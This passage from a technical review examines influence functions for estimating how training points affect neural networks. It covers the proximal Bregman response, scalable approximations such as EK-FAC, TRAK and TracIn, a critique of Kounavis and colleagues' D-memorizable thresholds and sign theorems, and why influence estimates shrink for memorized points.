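where $\theta^s$ are the parameters at the end of training, whether or not they are a minimum.

This repair makes the formula computable but changes what it estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between the estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

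- Retraining from scratch can reach a different solution from retraining that starts at the finished network.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- If the network had not converged, further training changes it even when no point is removed.
- The formula extends a curved response in a straight line.
- Computing the inverse approximately adds numerical error.

For logistic regression, all five parts were small. For neural networks, the first three dominated, and the last two were smaller by a factor of ten or more in most of them. The estimates were therefore accurate for something other than retraining, and Bae and colleagues identified it as the proximal Bregman response. It is the set of parameters that minimizes

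$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2.$$

The first term penalizes changes in the network's outputs on the training data. The quantity $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, is the amount by which the loss on point $i$ exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old output. For half the squared error, the label cancels out and $D_i$ is half the squared distance between the new and old outputs. In effect, the network's old predictions replace the training labels. The last term keeps the parameters near their old values. When $\epsilon = 0$, the trained parameters minimize the objective, even if training stopped early. The derivative of the minimizing parameters with respect to $\epsilon$, taken at $\epsilon = 0$, is exactly the damped formula above.

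Bae and colleagues trained networks on a tenth of MNIST and removed 20 randomly chosen training points, one at a time. They correlated the influence estimates for the test loss with three kinds of actual change.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished network | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
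| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations with retraining are poor, and some are negative. This may be partly because most MNIST digits have many close neighbors, so removing a random one has little real effect to predict, whereas Koh and Liang checked the most influential points. The correlations are also imprecise because there were only 20 removals per network.

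Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal Bregman response is still useful for finding influential or mislabeled examples, and can even be preferable to retraining because it leaves out changes that come only from training for longer. That argument is weaker for memorization, because the memorization score compares networks trained from scratch, and an estimate that closely matches the proximal Bregman response may not match that score. Grosse and colleagues also test their estimates against this response. They leave open how well it captures what happens in training, and expect it to miss large reorganizations of a network's internal representations.

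### Computing it for large models

Inverting the Hessian of a network with $p$ parameters takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix. Multiplying a Hessian by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, so they find $H^{-1}\nabla L(z', \hat\theta)$ by repeated multiplication. They do this once per test point, after which the influence of each training point takes only a gradient and a dot product. Self-influence needs a separate calculation for every training point, because each one is its own test point, and each calculation can take thousands of Hessian-vector multiplications.

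Later methods therefore store a compact approximation of the curvature and reuse it for every point. Schioppa and colleagues use Arnoldi iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian to find the directions with the largest curvature, and they keep only those directions. This made influence calculations 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than repeating the multiplications for each point, and allowed them to handle models with up to 300 million parameters. However, the approximation leaves out flat directions. In the two-weight model, keeping only the steepest direction would give the isolated point an influence of exactly zero.

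Kronecker-factored curvature treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Gauss-Newton Hessian with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices hold about 2 million numbers, compared with a trillion for the layer's full part of the Hessian. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, a version that corrects the curvature in each direction, on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, but only for some of the layers' parameters.

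*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the network by a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients. It shrinks each gradient to a short list of numbers by random projection, calculates influence in this smaller space, and averages over several networks trained on random subsets of the data. On two benchmarks, it predicted the effect of changing the training set as accurately as a method that retrains thousands of networks, and was 100 to 1,000 times faster. It also drops a correction for leverage, similar to the division by $1 - h_i$ in the previous section, because the correction made little difference to the results. For the isolated point in the two-weight model, however, that correction changes the estimate by a factor of about 100.

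The projection can also hide influential points. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions about the data, that projecting gradients from $d$ to $k$ dimensions can shrink a point's self-influence to about $k/d$ of its original size, but its influence on unrelated new points only to about $\sqrt{k/d}$. If $k$ is a ten-thousandth of $d$, self-influence shrinks about 10,000-fold and influence on unrelated points about 100-fold, so influential points may no longer stand out.

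TracIn, the method of Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, does without the Hessian. Whenever training takes a step on $z$, the loss at $z'$ falls by about the step size times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products over saved copies of the network from different stages of training:

$$\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(z', \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t),$$

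where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $\theta_t$ the parameters at stage $t$. A positive total means that $z$ helped. The calculation would be most faithful if training used one point at a time, but, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, that would be far too slow in practice. TracIn also estimates something different from an influence function, because it credits a point with its share of the training that took place and does not ask what the network would have learned from the other points if that one had been missing.

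## Sorting points by a threshold on influence

Kounavis and colleagues use the size of a point's influence on the parameters to sort training points into two kinds. They pick a threshold $D$ and call a training point $z$ D-memorizable if

$$\|H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)\|_1 > D,$$

and D-generalizable if the left side is at most $D$. The vector inside the bars is the point's influence on the parameters, without the factor $1/n$ that turns it into an estimate of the change after removal. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries, and the definition measures those entries along the principal directions $u_j$ of the Hessian. If $a_j = u_j^\top \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ is the point's gradient in direction $u_j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the curvature there, the norm is

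$$\sum_j \frac{|a_j|}{\lambda_j}.$$

A point gets a large norm if it has a large gradient, or a moderate gradient in a flat direction. The definition is based on the paper's claim, described earlier, that isolated points move the parameters much more than clustered ones do.

For recommendation and language systems with billions of training points and up to trillions of parameters, Kounavis and colleagues propose keeping every memorizable point and training on only a sample of the generalizable ones. This would shorten training and might improve accuracy. They support the method with definitions and proofs but report no experiments.

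The two-weight model gives a first check.

| Training point | Norm | Change in weights after retraining without it | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clustered point | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Isolated point | 0.99 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Mislabeled point | 2.00 | 0.020 | 0 |

Both unusual points have norms far above those of the ordinary points. The model memorizes only the isolated point, but the mislabeled point has the largest norm even though the model never predicts its label, so no threshold $D$ selects the isolated point alone. The isolated point's norm is also far too small for its real effect on the weights, for reasons the next section explains.

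### The theorem about signs

Sorting points by their norms requires a threshold, which the definition does not specify. Kounavis and colleagues try to avoid this problem with a theorem about the sign of a point's influence on the loss at a test point $z_t$. They conclude that the sign indicates whether a point is one to memorize or one to generalize upon.

Let $b_j$ be the test point's gradient in direction $u_j$, and $M$ the largest of the absolute values $|b_j|$. In Koh and Liang's convention, the influence of $z$ on the test point is

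$$I(z_t, z) = -\sum_j \frac{a_j b_j}{\lambda_j},$$

so a positive value means that $z$ raises the loss at $z_t$. For each training point, let $T^+$ be the sum of the products $a_j b_j$ that are positive, and $T^-$ the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. Let $\mathcal{T}^+$ and $\mathcal{T}^-$ be the smallest values of $T^+$ and $T^-$ across the whole training set. The two thresholds are

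$$D^+ = \frac{\mathcal{T}^+}{\lambda_{\max} M}, \qquad D^- = \frac{\mathcal{T}^-}{\lambda_{\max} M},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. The theorem is that a training point with positive influence on $z_t$ is $D^+$-memorizable, and one with negative influence is $D^-$-memorizable.

The proof for positive influence takes five steps:

1. Split the sum $\sum_j a_j b_j/\lambda_j$ into its positive terms, with total $P$, and its negative terms, with total $-Q$. Positive influence means that the whole sum is negative, so $Q > P$.
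2. No $|b_j|$ exceeds $M$, so $Q$ is at most $M$ times the norm of $z$.
3. No curvature exceeds $\lambda_{\max}$, so $P$ is at least $T^+/\lambda_{\max}$.
4. The value of $T^+$ for this point is at least the minimum $\mathcal{T}^+$.
5. Together, $M$ times the norm is at least $Q$, which is greater than $P$, which is at least $\mathcal{T}^+/\lambda_{\max}$. Dividing by $M$ gives a norm greater than $D^+$.

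For negative influence, $P$ and $Q$ change places and the same steps lead to $D^-$. The proof is correct.

### Every point passes

The theorem does not separate memorizable points from generalizable ones, because both signs lead to "memorizable". Only the thresholds could separate them, and they are too low to do so.

Without the assumption about the sign, every $|b_j|$ is still at most $M$, so $M$ times the norm is at least $P + Q$. Steps 3 and 4 show that $P + Q$ is at least $(\mathcal{T}^+ + \mathcal{T}^-)/\lambda_{\max}$. Dividing by $M$ shows that the norm of every training point is at least $D^+ + D^-$, whichever way the point influences the test point. Both thresholds therefore lie at or below the smallest norm in the training set. Knowing the sign adds only that the norm is strictly greater than the threshold.

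For example, suppose a hypothetical model has two parameters with curvatures 1 and 0.1, and the test point's gradient is (1, 1). The training set has four points whose gradients sum to zero, as they must at a minimum without a regularization penalty.

| Training point | Gradient | Influence on the test point | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, −0.2) | +1.7 | 2.3 |
| A′ | (−0.3, 0.2) | −1.7 | 2.3 |
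| B | (0.5, −0.04) | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| B′ | (−0.5, 0.04) | +0.1 | 0.9 |

Here $D^+$ and $D^-$ are both 0.04, and all four norms are far above that. A threshold of 1 would separate A and A′ from B and B′, but each group would contain one point with positive influence and one with negative influence, because reversing a gradient reverses the sign of the influence and leaves the norm unchanged. This can happen with real data when, for example, a logistic regression assigns an input a probability of 50%. Two training points with that input and opposite labels then have opposite gradients. Their norms are equal, so any $D$ puts them in the same class, but their influences on any test point have opposite signs.

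The sign of a training point's influence depends on which test point the researcher picks, while the definition doesn't involve a test point. For a test point with gradient (−1, −1), all four signs in the table would flip. At a minimum of the training loss with no penalty term, the influences of all training points on any test point sum to zero. So unless they are all zero, some are positive and some negative, whatever the training set contains.

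The thresholds will usually be close to zero, because each one depends on a minimum over all training points. A single point with a near-zero gradient has near-zero values of both $T^+$ and $T^-$, which is enough to bring both thresholds close to zero. A network that has fitted most of its training set has thousands of such points. In the two-weight model, both thresholds are exactly zero for every test point, because the ordinary points and the mislabeled one push $w_1$ in opposite directions and neither affects $w_2$. All 101 points therefore count as memorizable, including the 99 that correspond to tabbies.

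Using the training point itself as the test point doesn't help. As the previous section showed, self-influence in this convention is never positive, so its sign can't separate the points. Each product $a_j b_j$ becomes a square, so $T^-$ is zero for that point, and therefore $D^-$ is too. The theorem then reduces to the fact that a nonzero gradient has a nonzero norm.

A small change to the proof gives a more useful result. The inequality in step 2 also holds for the whole sum, so

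$$\|H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)\|_1 \;\geq\; \frac{|I(z_t, z)|}{M}.$$

A point with a strong influence on any test point, helpful or harmful, must therefore have a large norm. The size of the influence thus gives the information for which the theorem uses the sign. For A, the influence gives a lower bound of 1.7 on the norm, which is 2.3. But a point with a large norm can have little influence on a particular test point. A, for example, would have none on a test point with the gradient (1, 0.15).

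### When the sign only compares labels

Later in the same paper, Kounavis and colleagues prove another theorem about the sign of influence, for a model whose last layer is a linear classifier with labels 0 and 1, trained with log loss. Its main assumptions are that the features reaching the classifier are never negative and that the classifier's inverse Hessian has "almost positive" elements, meaning that any negative entries are too small to matter. Under these assumptions, a training point has negative influence on a test point if they have the same label and positive influence if they don't.

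The proof starts from the gradient for weight $i$, which is $(p - y)u_i$ for an input with features $u_i$, label $y$ and predicted probability $p$ for the label 1. If the features are non-negative, the gradient's entries are all non-negative when the label is 0 and all non-positive when the label is 1. If the inverse Hessian also has no negative entries, every term in the influence formula has the same sign, and that sign depends only on whether the two points' labels match.

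Under this theorem, the sign of a training photo's influence cannot distinguish a tabby from a hairless cat. When the test photo shows a cat, a tabby, a hairless cat and a dog mislabeled "cat" all have negative influence because they share the label "cat". Kounavis and colleagues conclude that removing training points labeled 0 would improve predictions on points labeled 1 and worsen them on points labeled 0, so one could tune the ratio of the two classes to suit a chosen measure of accuracy.

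The assumption about the inverse Hessian conflicts with the one about the features. For this classifier, the Hessian entry for weights $i$ and $j$ is the average of $p(1-p)u_iu_j$ over the training set, which is never negative if the features aren't. According to a lemma in *Inferring Multidimensional Rates of Aging from Cross-Sectional Data* (2018), an invertible matrix without negative entries can have an inverse without negative entries only if it has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. The Hessian has more than that, because the entries that pair the classifier's bias (a constant added to every output) with each feature in use are positive. *Sign Patterns of Inverse Doubly-Nonnegative Matrices* (Roy and Xue, 2019) proves a stronger result, which implies that every row of this inverse contains a negative entry. The theorem can therefore apply only if all those negative entries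 happen to be negligible.

With a single feature, it is easy to work out when they are not. Let $m$ and $s^2$ be the mean and variance of the feature over the training set, with each point weighted by $p(1-p)$. For two points with the same label and features $u_t$ and $u_p$, the influence has the opposite sign to

$$1 + \frac{(u_t - m)(u_p - m)}{s^2}.$$

If $m$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.2, a training point at 0.1 and a test point at 0.9 give 1 − 4 = −3. The influence is positive, so the training point raises the loss at the test point if the two have the same label. If both have the label 1, more weight on the training point flattens the classifier's slope and lowers its predicted probability at 0.9.

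The same thing happened with real data in Koh and Liang's handwritten-digit experiment, where many of the training points that hurt the model on a test 7 were other 7s.

In *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) looked at how often labels predict the sign of influence in a language model. They computed the product of the last-layer gradients, without the Hessian, for pairs of correctly labeled film reviews. Two reviews with the same label almost always helped each other. For reviews with different labels, the scores had a sharp peak at zero and were equally likely to be positive or negative. They argue that the sign depends on how the two inputs' features line up and, when the labels differ, also on how the gradients at the outputs line up, so small disturbances can flip it.

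### Choosing D

The norm is never negative, so its sign can't be used to sort points. A researcher has to choose the threshold $D$ directly, and the definition doesn't specify a value. A cut-off of 0.5 on the memorization score is also a convention, but that score is a difference between two probabilities, so 0.5 means the same thing for any model. The norm has no fixed range, and several things change it without changing what the model does.

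Changing an input's units can change how points rank by influence norm, as well as the scale of the norms. Suppose we express the second input of the two-weight model in a unit a hundred times smaller, so that the isolated point moves from (0, 1) to (0, 100), and adjust the penalty to match. The trained model makes the same predictions, but its second weight is 0.0099 instead of 0.99. The isolated point's norm also falls from 0.99 to 0.0099, below the 0.020 of the ordinary points.

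Neural networks allow similar changes even when the data stay the same. Many of them use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) explains that multiplying each layer's weights by a positive constant leaves such a network's output unchanged, as long as the constants multiply to one. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) shows a two-layer network before and after such a rescaling, with identical predictions but different curvatures. The rescaled networks form a continuous curve along which the loss without a penalty is constant, so the Hessian lacks the inverse that the definition of influence requires.

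Damping makes the Hessian invertible, but the damping constant $\lambda$ then affects the norm. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) points out that when the Hessian has very low rank, with curvature in only a few directions, the damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by $\lambda$. The norm is then roughly the size of the gradient divided by $\lambda$, so it no longer reflects how isolated a point is. Halving $\lambda$ roughly doubles every norm, and the threshold $D$ would have to double too.

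**Data size.** If the cluster in the two-weight model grows from 100 points to 10,000, with still only one mislabeled, the isolated point's norm rises from 0.99 to 98, although removing it still moves the weights by 0.990. The mislabeled point's norm stays at 2.0, so the isolated point now ranks above it. Conversely, copying the entire training set ten times and scaling the penalty by the same factor leaves every norm unchanged, although removing one copy of a point now has far less effect.

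The L1 norm of a vector depends on the choice of axes. A vector of length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if it lies along an axis and 1.41 if it lies halfway between two axes. In a network with 1.65 million parameters, the choice of axes can change the L1 norm by a factor of up to about 1,285. The definition therefore has to specify the Hessian's principal directions, but finding all of these for a large network is infeasible. The iterative methods from the previous section produce the vector $H^{-1}\nabla L$ without them. The vector's ordinary length would be a more practical measure, because it is the same for any perpendicular set of axes. The inequality between influence and norm also holds for this length if the length of the test gradient replaces $M$.

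### Influence from the classifier alone

Kounavis and colleagues also propose two shortcuts, because the full Hessian of the systems they have in mind would have quadrillions of entries or more. One splits the network into a large featurizer and a small classifier that takes the featurizer's output, and computes gradients and the Hessian only for the classifier's parameters. This might reduce the number of parameters involved from hundreds of millions to thousands.

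Influence computed from the classifier's parameters alone is provably close to the full influence if the largest eigenvalues of the inverse Hessian, which correspond to the directions where the loss is flattest, belong to directions that consist almost entirely of classifier parameters. Checking this condition requires the curvature of the whole network, which the shortcut is meant to avoid computing. The classifier-only formula also does not describe what removing a point would do, because the classifier and the featurizer train together.

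If the Hessian $H$ is positive definite, computing a point's self-influence from only the classifier's parameters can underestimate it but not overestimate it. The full value $g^\top H^{-1} g$ is the maximum of $2g^\top v - v^\top H v$ over all parameter changes $v$, and restricting $v$ to the classifier's parameters cannot increase that maximum.

Two findings suggest the underestimate is large for memorized points. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a network, almost none of the memorized CIFAR-100 photos still counted as memorized. Bernstein and colleagues could separate memorized noise images from ordinary photos by curvature in a network's first layer but not in its last.

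Direct comparisons of last-layer and full-network influence have given mixed results. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) used influence to find the training points most exposed to membership inference. On a CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer version took 30 seconds and found the exposed points better than the full-network version, which took more than two hours. However, the full-network calculation needed a damping of 10 to converge, which distorts the estimates, so it is unclear how the last-layer version compares with an accurate full-network calculation.

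*Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) reports the opposite. The method uses influence to build prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value in a set share of cases. When the method used only the last layer, the intervals contained the true value far too rarely on three of the data sets, but a variant that recalibrated them on separate data corrected this.

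In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested a milder simplification that keeps every layer but ignores the curvature between layers. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 retraining runs per setting, and checked how well influence predicted the effect of leaving out random halves of the data. More accurate Hessians consistently gave better predictions. Ignoring the curvature between layers accounted for about 9% of the accuracy lost between the exact Hessian and the crudest approximation at a depth of one layer, and about 26% at a depth of eight. The classifier-only shortcut ignores this curvature and also drops the other layers, so it is poorly suited to deep networks.

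### Influence from a sampled Hessian

The other shortcut keeps all the chosen parameters but averages the Hessian over a subset of the training points. Kounavis and colleagues give conditions under which the shortcut multiplies the influence of every training point on a fixed test point by the same constant. The ranking of the points then stays the same, or reverses if the constant is negative.

The theorem requires that the test point's gradient not be perpendicular to that of any training point, and that certain terms measuring the mismatch between the sampled and the full Hessian be negligible for every training point. These conditions are demanding, but Kounavis and colleagues conjecture that many subsets meet them. They suggest finding a suitable subset size by searching, for example by random sampling, for subsets that approximately meet the conditions. A researcher could then draw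 two subsets of that size and check that switching between them affects all influence values uniformly. The theorem covers only a fixed test point, not self-influence, where the test point changes with each training point, or the norm in the definition of D-memorizable points.

Estimating the Hessian from a sample is riskiest for isolated points, because few or no other points share their directions. In the two-weight model, a random sample of 50 points includes the isolated one about half the time. If it does, the isolated point's norm is 0.49. If it doesn't, only the penalty provides curvature in that direction, and the norm is 100. The norm of 100 better predicts the effect of removing the point, since dividing it by the 101 points gives 0.99, the change that retraining produces. An ordinary point's norm changes by about 1% either way. Without a penalty, the Hessian of a sample that missed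 the isolated point would not be invertible. Two samples that both missed it would pass the suggested check because their Hessians would agree, although both would differ from the full Hessian.

*Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) gives a more practical condition for LiSSA, an iterative method that estimates the Hessian from a new batch of training points at each step. The batches have to be large enough, or the calculation may never converge. The required size depends on the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton Hessian and the sum of all its eigenvalues.

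### Ranking in place of sorting

The norm is still useful for ranking points, and an older result supports using it to choose a training sample. Ting and Brochu (2017), in *Optimal Sub-sampling with Influence Functions*, which Kounavis and colleagues cite, ask how to pick a sample so that a model trained on it comes as close as possible to the model trained on all the data. They include point $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, independently of the others, and give each included point a weight of $1/\pi_i$ to make up for the ones left out. If $\psi_i$ is the influence of the point on the parameters, the error from sampling is smallest when

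$$\sum_i \frac{\|\psi_i\|^2}{\pi_i}$$

is as small as possible for a given expected sample size. The solution is to make each probability proportional to the norm $\|\psi_i\|$, up to a maximum of 1. Ting and Brochu also set a minimum probability, because a point with a tiny probability would get an enormous weight whenever it was drawn.

For the two-weight model and an expected sample of four points, this rule includes the mislabeled point every time, the isolated point 99% of the time, and each ordinary point 2% of the time. A typical sample has two ordinary points, each with a weight of about 49. Training on that weighted sample gives $w_1 \approx 0.98$, the same as training on all 101 points. Without the weights, the mislabeled point would count half as much as the two ordinary points together, and $w_1$ would be 0.33. Kounavis and colleagues propose keeping the memorizable points and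 sampling the rest, but they do not mention weights. Without weights, the sample would contain too many unusual points, including mislabeled ones.

Ting and Brochu tested their method on least-squares and quantile regression. On a data set of 45,730 protein structures, it needed a third to a half as many points as uniform sampling to reach the same error. The gain for least squares was larger on a set of 38,644 news articles, but the best method there used only the size of the residual, because their approximation of the inverse matrix was poor. *Model-specific Data Subsampling with Influence Functions* (2020) proves that a related method, which picks points one after another, beats random sampling when influence varies enough between points. Neither result shows that training on the chosen sample makes a model more accurate than training on all the data, which is the improvement Kounavis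 and colleagues hope for.

Ranking points by their influence on the parameters still depends on the units of the inputs. Ting and Brochu's alternative, the influence on the model's predictions for the training set, avoids this. For least squares without a penalty, its size is $|r_i|\sqrt{h_i}$, the residual times the square root of the leverage, and rescaling an input changes neither factor. In the two-weight model, this gives about 0.002 for an ordinary point, 0.01 for the isolated, memorized one and 0.2 for the mislabeled one. The order is the same as for the norm, so the mislabeled point still ranks above the memorized one.

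Self-influence also doesn't depend on units, and *DiffInf* (2026) uses it to score face photos whose labels may be wrong. The idea is that mislabeled photos still have large gradients near the end of training, when correctly labeled photos have small ones. This holds only until the network fits the wrong labels.

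## Why influence shrinks for points fitted almost perfectly

Once a network has fitted a photo's wrong label, its error on that photo is small, as it is on every other point it has memorized. A training point's gradient is proportional to its residual, so when the residual is close to zero, the influence function's estimate of the effect of removing the point is too. But the network may have fitted the point only because it trained on it, in which case the true effect of removing it is large.

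### Estimates for the isolated and the mislabeled point

In the two-weight model, the penalty constant $k$ determines how closely the model fits the isolated point. The table compares the weight change that influence predicts for removing a point with the change from retraining without it.

| $k$ | Isolated point, estimate | Retrained | Mislabeled point, estimate | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
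| 10 | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.0172 | 0.0173 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0195 | 0.0197 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.91 | 0.0198 | 0.0200 |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.990 | 0.0198 | 0.0200 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.999 | 0.0198 | 0.0200 |

The estimate for the mislabeled point is always within about 1% of the true effect. For the isolated point, it is close only at $k = 10$, where the model hardly fits the point. As $k$ falls, the true effect rises toward 1, but the estimate peaks at 0.25 and then drops toward zero. The estimate is the same at $k = 10$ and $k = 0.1$, although the true effect is ten times as large at $k = 0.1$.

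At $k = 1$, a cut-off of 0.1 on the estimated change would sort the two points correctly, since the model memorizes the isolated point and never fits the mislabeled one. Below a $k$ of about 0.02, the mislabeled point has the larger estimated change, so no cut-off sorts them correctly. At $k = 0.01$, for example, a cut-off of 0.015 would classify the memorized point as generalizable and the unmemorized one as memorizable. This cut-off is about 1.5 on the scale of Kounavis and colleagues' threshold $D$, which leaves out the division by the 101 points.

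### The missing factor is one minus the leverage

The size of the error follows from the exact formula for removing a point, given earlier. Write $A = X^\top X + kI$, and let $r_i' = r_i/(1 - h_i)$ be the point's residual under a model trained without it. The exact change in the weights is then $-A^{-1} x_i\, r_i'$. The influence estimate is $-A^{-1} x_i\, r_i$, which is identical except that it uses the residual of the model that did train on the point. Therefore

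$$\text{estimate} = (1 - h_i) \times \text{true change}.$$

With $k = 0.01$, the factor is 0.99 for a clustered point and 0.0099 for the isolated one. The rule is exact for this model and for any linear regression with such a penalty.

The exact formula also shows that removing a point has the same effect as keeping it and changing its label to the prediction of a model trained without it. For the isolated point, that means changing the label from 1 to 0. The influence estimate equals the effect of changing the label only to the current prediction, from 1 to 0.99.

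The straight-line estimate is so poor because the second weight changes little until the isolated point is almost entirely removed. If the point counts $s$ times instead of once, the second weight is $s/(s + k)$. With $k = 0.01$, it falls from 0.990 to 0.980 when $s$ falls to a half, and to 0.909 when $s$ is a tenth. Half of the total change happens after $s$ drops below 0.01. Influence measures the slope at $s = 1$, where the second weight barely changes with $s$.

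With the log loss that classifiers normally use, how much influence shrinks depends on which quantity it estimates. Suppose the model trains on the isolated point with $k = 0.01$. The second weight becomes 3.36 and the label gets a probability of 0.966, compared with 0 and 0.5 if the point is left out. The influence estimate of the change in the weight is 0.79, about a quarter of the actual change. The estimate of the rise in the point's own loss when it is left out is 0.027, while the actual rise is 0.66.

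At $k = 0.0001$, the estimated weight change is still 0.88 (the true change is 7.2), but the estimated rise in the loss is 0.0006, while the true rise is 0.69. The weight estimate doesn't go to zero because the formula divides the point's gradient by its curvature, and the two shrink together. Self-influence contains the gradient twice, so it still goes to zero. Damping of 0.01 would also reduce the weight estimate, from 0.88 to 0.07.

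### Influence as label sensitivity times the residual

Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, isolate the role of the residual in a much wider class of models. They define a matrix $J$ whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which prediction $i$ changes with the label of training point $j$. Let $\mathcal{I}_{ij}$ be the rate at which the same prediction changes with the point's weight in the training loss. For squared error, logistic loss and Poisson regression, they prove that

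$$\mathcal{I}_{ij} = J_{ij}\, r_j$$

wherever the gradient of the training objective is zero and its Hessian has an inverse.

The proof compares the gradient of a point's loss with the change in that gradient when the point's label rises by one unit. The loss gradient is $-r_j$ times the gradient of the model's output at the point, and the change is minus the output gradient. Both pass through the same inverse Hessian, so their effects differ only by the factor $r_j$. For the isolated point in the two-weight model, $J$ is 0.99 at the point itself and the residual is 0.0099, which multiply to give the estimate of 0.0098.

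If all the residuals go to zero while the entries of $J$ stay bounded, every influence goes to zero. Geertsema and Geertsema call this interpolation collapse. The condition on $J$ fails for the log-loss example above, where the sensitivity of the weight to the label grows as the penalty shrinks, so the estimated weight change doesn't vanish.

The shrinkage can be derived exactly for kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity between inputs. If $K$ contains the similarities among the training points, $K_Q$ those between new inputs and training points, and $\lambda$ is the penalty, then the derivative of the predictions with respect to the training labels is $J = K_Q(K + \lambda I)^{-1}$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, $J$ approaches the finite matrix $K_Q K^{-1}$, while the residuals and the influences vanish.

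Geertsema and Geertsema checked this on 2,000 simulated points by changing one label at a time and refitting. They scored each method by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction of the shifts and 0 for always predicting the average shift. $J$ scored 1.000 at every penalty $\lambda$. Influence scored 0.131 at $\lambda = 0.1$, −0.062 at 0.001 and −0.002 at 0.000001. At the smallest of these penalties, it predicted almost no change.

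They ran similar tests on small neural networks with one hidden layer. After each label change, they resumed training the network until it converged again.

| Data | Training points | $R^2$ of $J$ | $R^2$ of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression (Friedman #1) | 2,000 | 0.998 | −0.416 |
| Gamma-ray telescope events (MAGIC) | 14,265 | 1.000 | −0.203 |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 1,000,000 | 0.991 | −0.208 |
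| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2,000 | 0.924 | −0.203 |

Shrinkage explains only part of these scores. On the first three data sets, the main problem was the sign of the residuals. A model overshoots some labels and undershoots others, so multiplying by the residual flips the direction of some predicted shifts. Shrinkage is clear on MNIST, where the network typically gave the correct class a probability of about 0.92 and the predicted shifts varied only a tenth as much as the real ones. Influence also predicted the same shift whichever wrong class the label was changed to.

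All of these experiments changed labels rather than removing points. Geertsema and Geertsema stress that influence correctly measures sensitivity to a point's weight, so its failure to predict label changes isn't a flaw in the formula. For memorization, the useful result is that the influence formula contains the factor $r_j$, which training drives toward zero. In the linear model, the exact effect of removing the point instead contains $r_j'$, which training on the point doesn't shrink.

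### Fragile estimates in networks

There was evidence that influence estimates go wrong in networks before this explanation was proposed. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) first trained a network small enough that they could compute its Hessian exactly, using Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each. To find the true effect of a point, they removed it and trained the already trained network for another 7,500 steps. The rank correlation between the estimates and these effects was 0.97 for a network trained with a penalty on large parameters and 0.508 without one. It fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 units to 50, and it was also lower in deeper networks.

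The penalty has the effect the two-weight model would suggest, since a smaller $k$ gives the isolated point higher leverage. In *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Zhang and Zhang (2021) worked this out for very wide networks with one hidden layer, which behave almost like kernel regression when trained with squared error. They trace the main error in the influence estimate to the gap between the network's prediction at a training point and the prediction it would have made had it been trained without that point, which is the gap between $r_i$ and $r_i'$.

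They prove that, apart from a term that is usually small, the relative error of the estimate is at least

$$\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\min} + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. If $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\lambda_{\min}$, the estimate misses nearly the whole effect. On 5,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the error was also larger for training points in sparser regions of the data. Influence therefore does worst on the points that memorization is about.

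In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the original Iris experiments 50 times with different random starts and found no significant effect of width or depth. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation was significant only for a small, fully connected network. They blame the way researchers check the estimates. When they removed a training point and continued training, the loss sometimes jumped sharply, a sign that the network had left its original minimum.

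Bae and colleagues found that influence functions agreed poorly with retraining but closely with the proximal Bregman response. They saw no strong effect of depth either. A stronger penalty reduced all five parts of the discrepancy, and a wider network reduced the part that comes from approximating a curved response with a straight line.

In the two-weight model, that straight-line part accounts for the entire error. The loss has a single minimum, training reaches it, the calculation uses no damping and the inverse is exact, so the other four parts are zero. Bae and colleagues found the straight-line part to be small in networks, but they measured it on randomly chosen points. The average error on those points can be small even if the error on memorized points is large.

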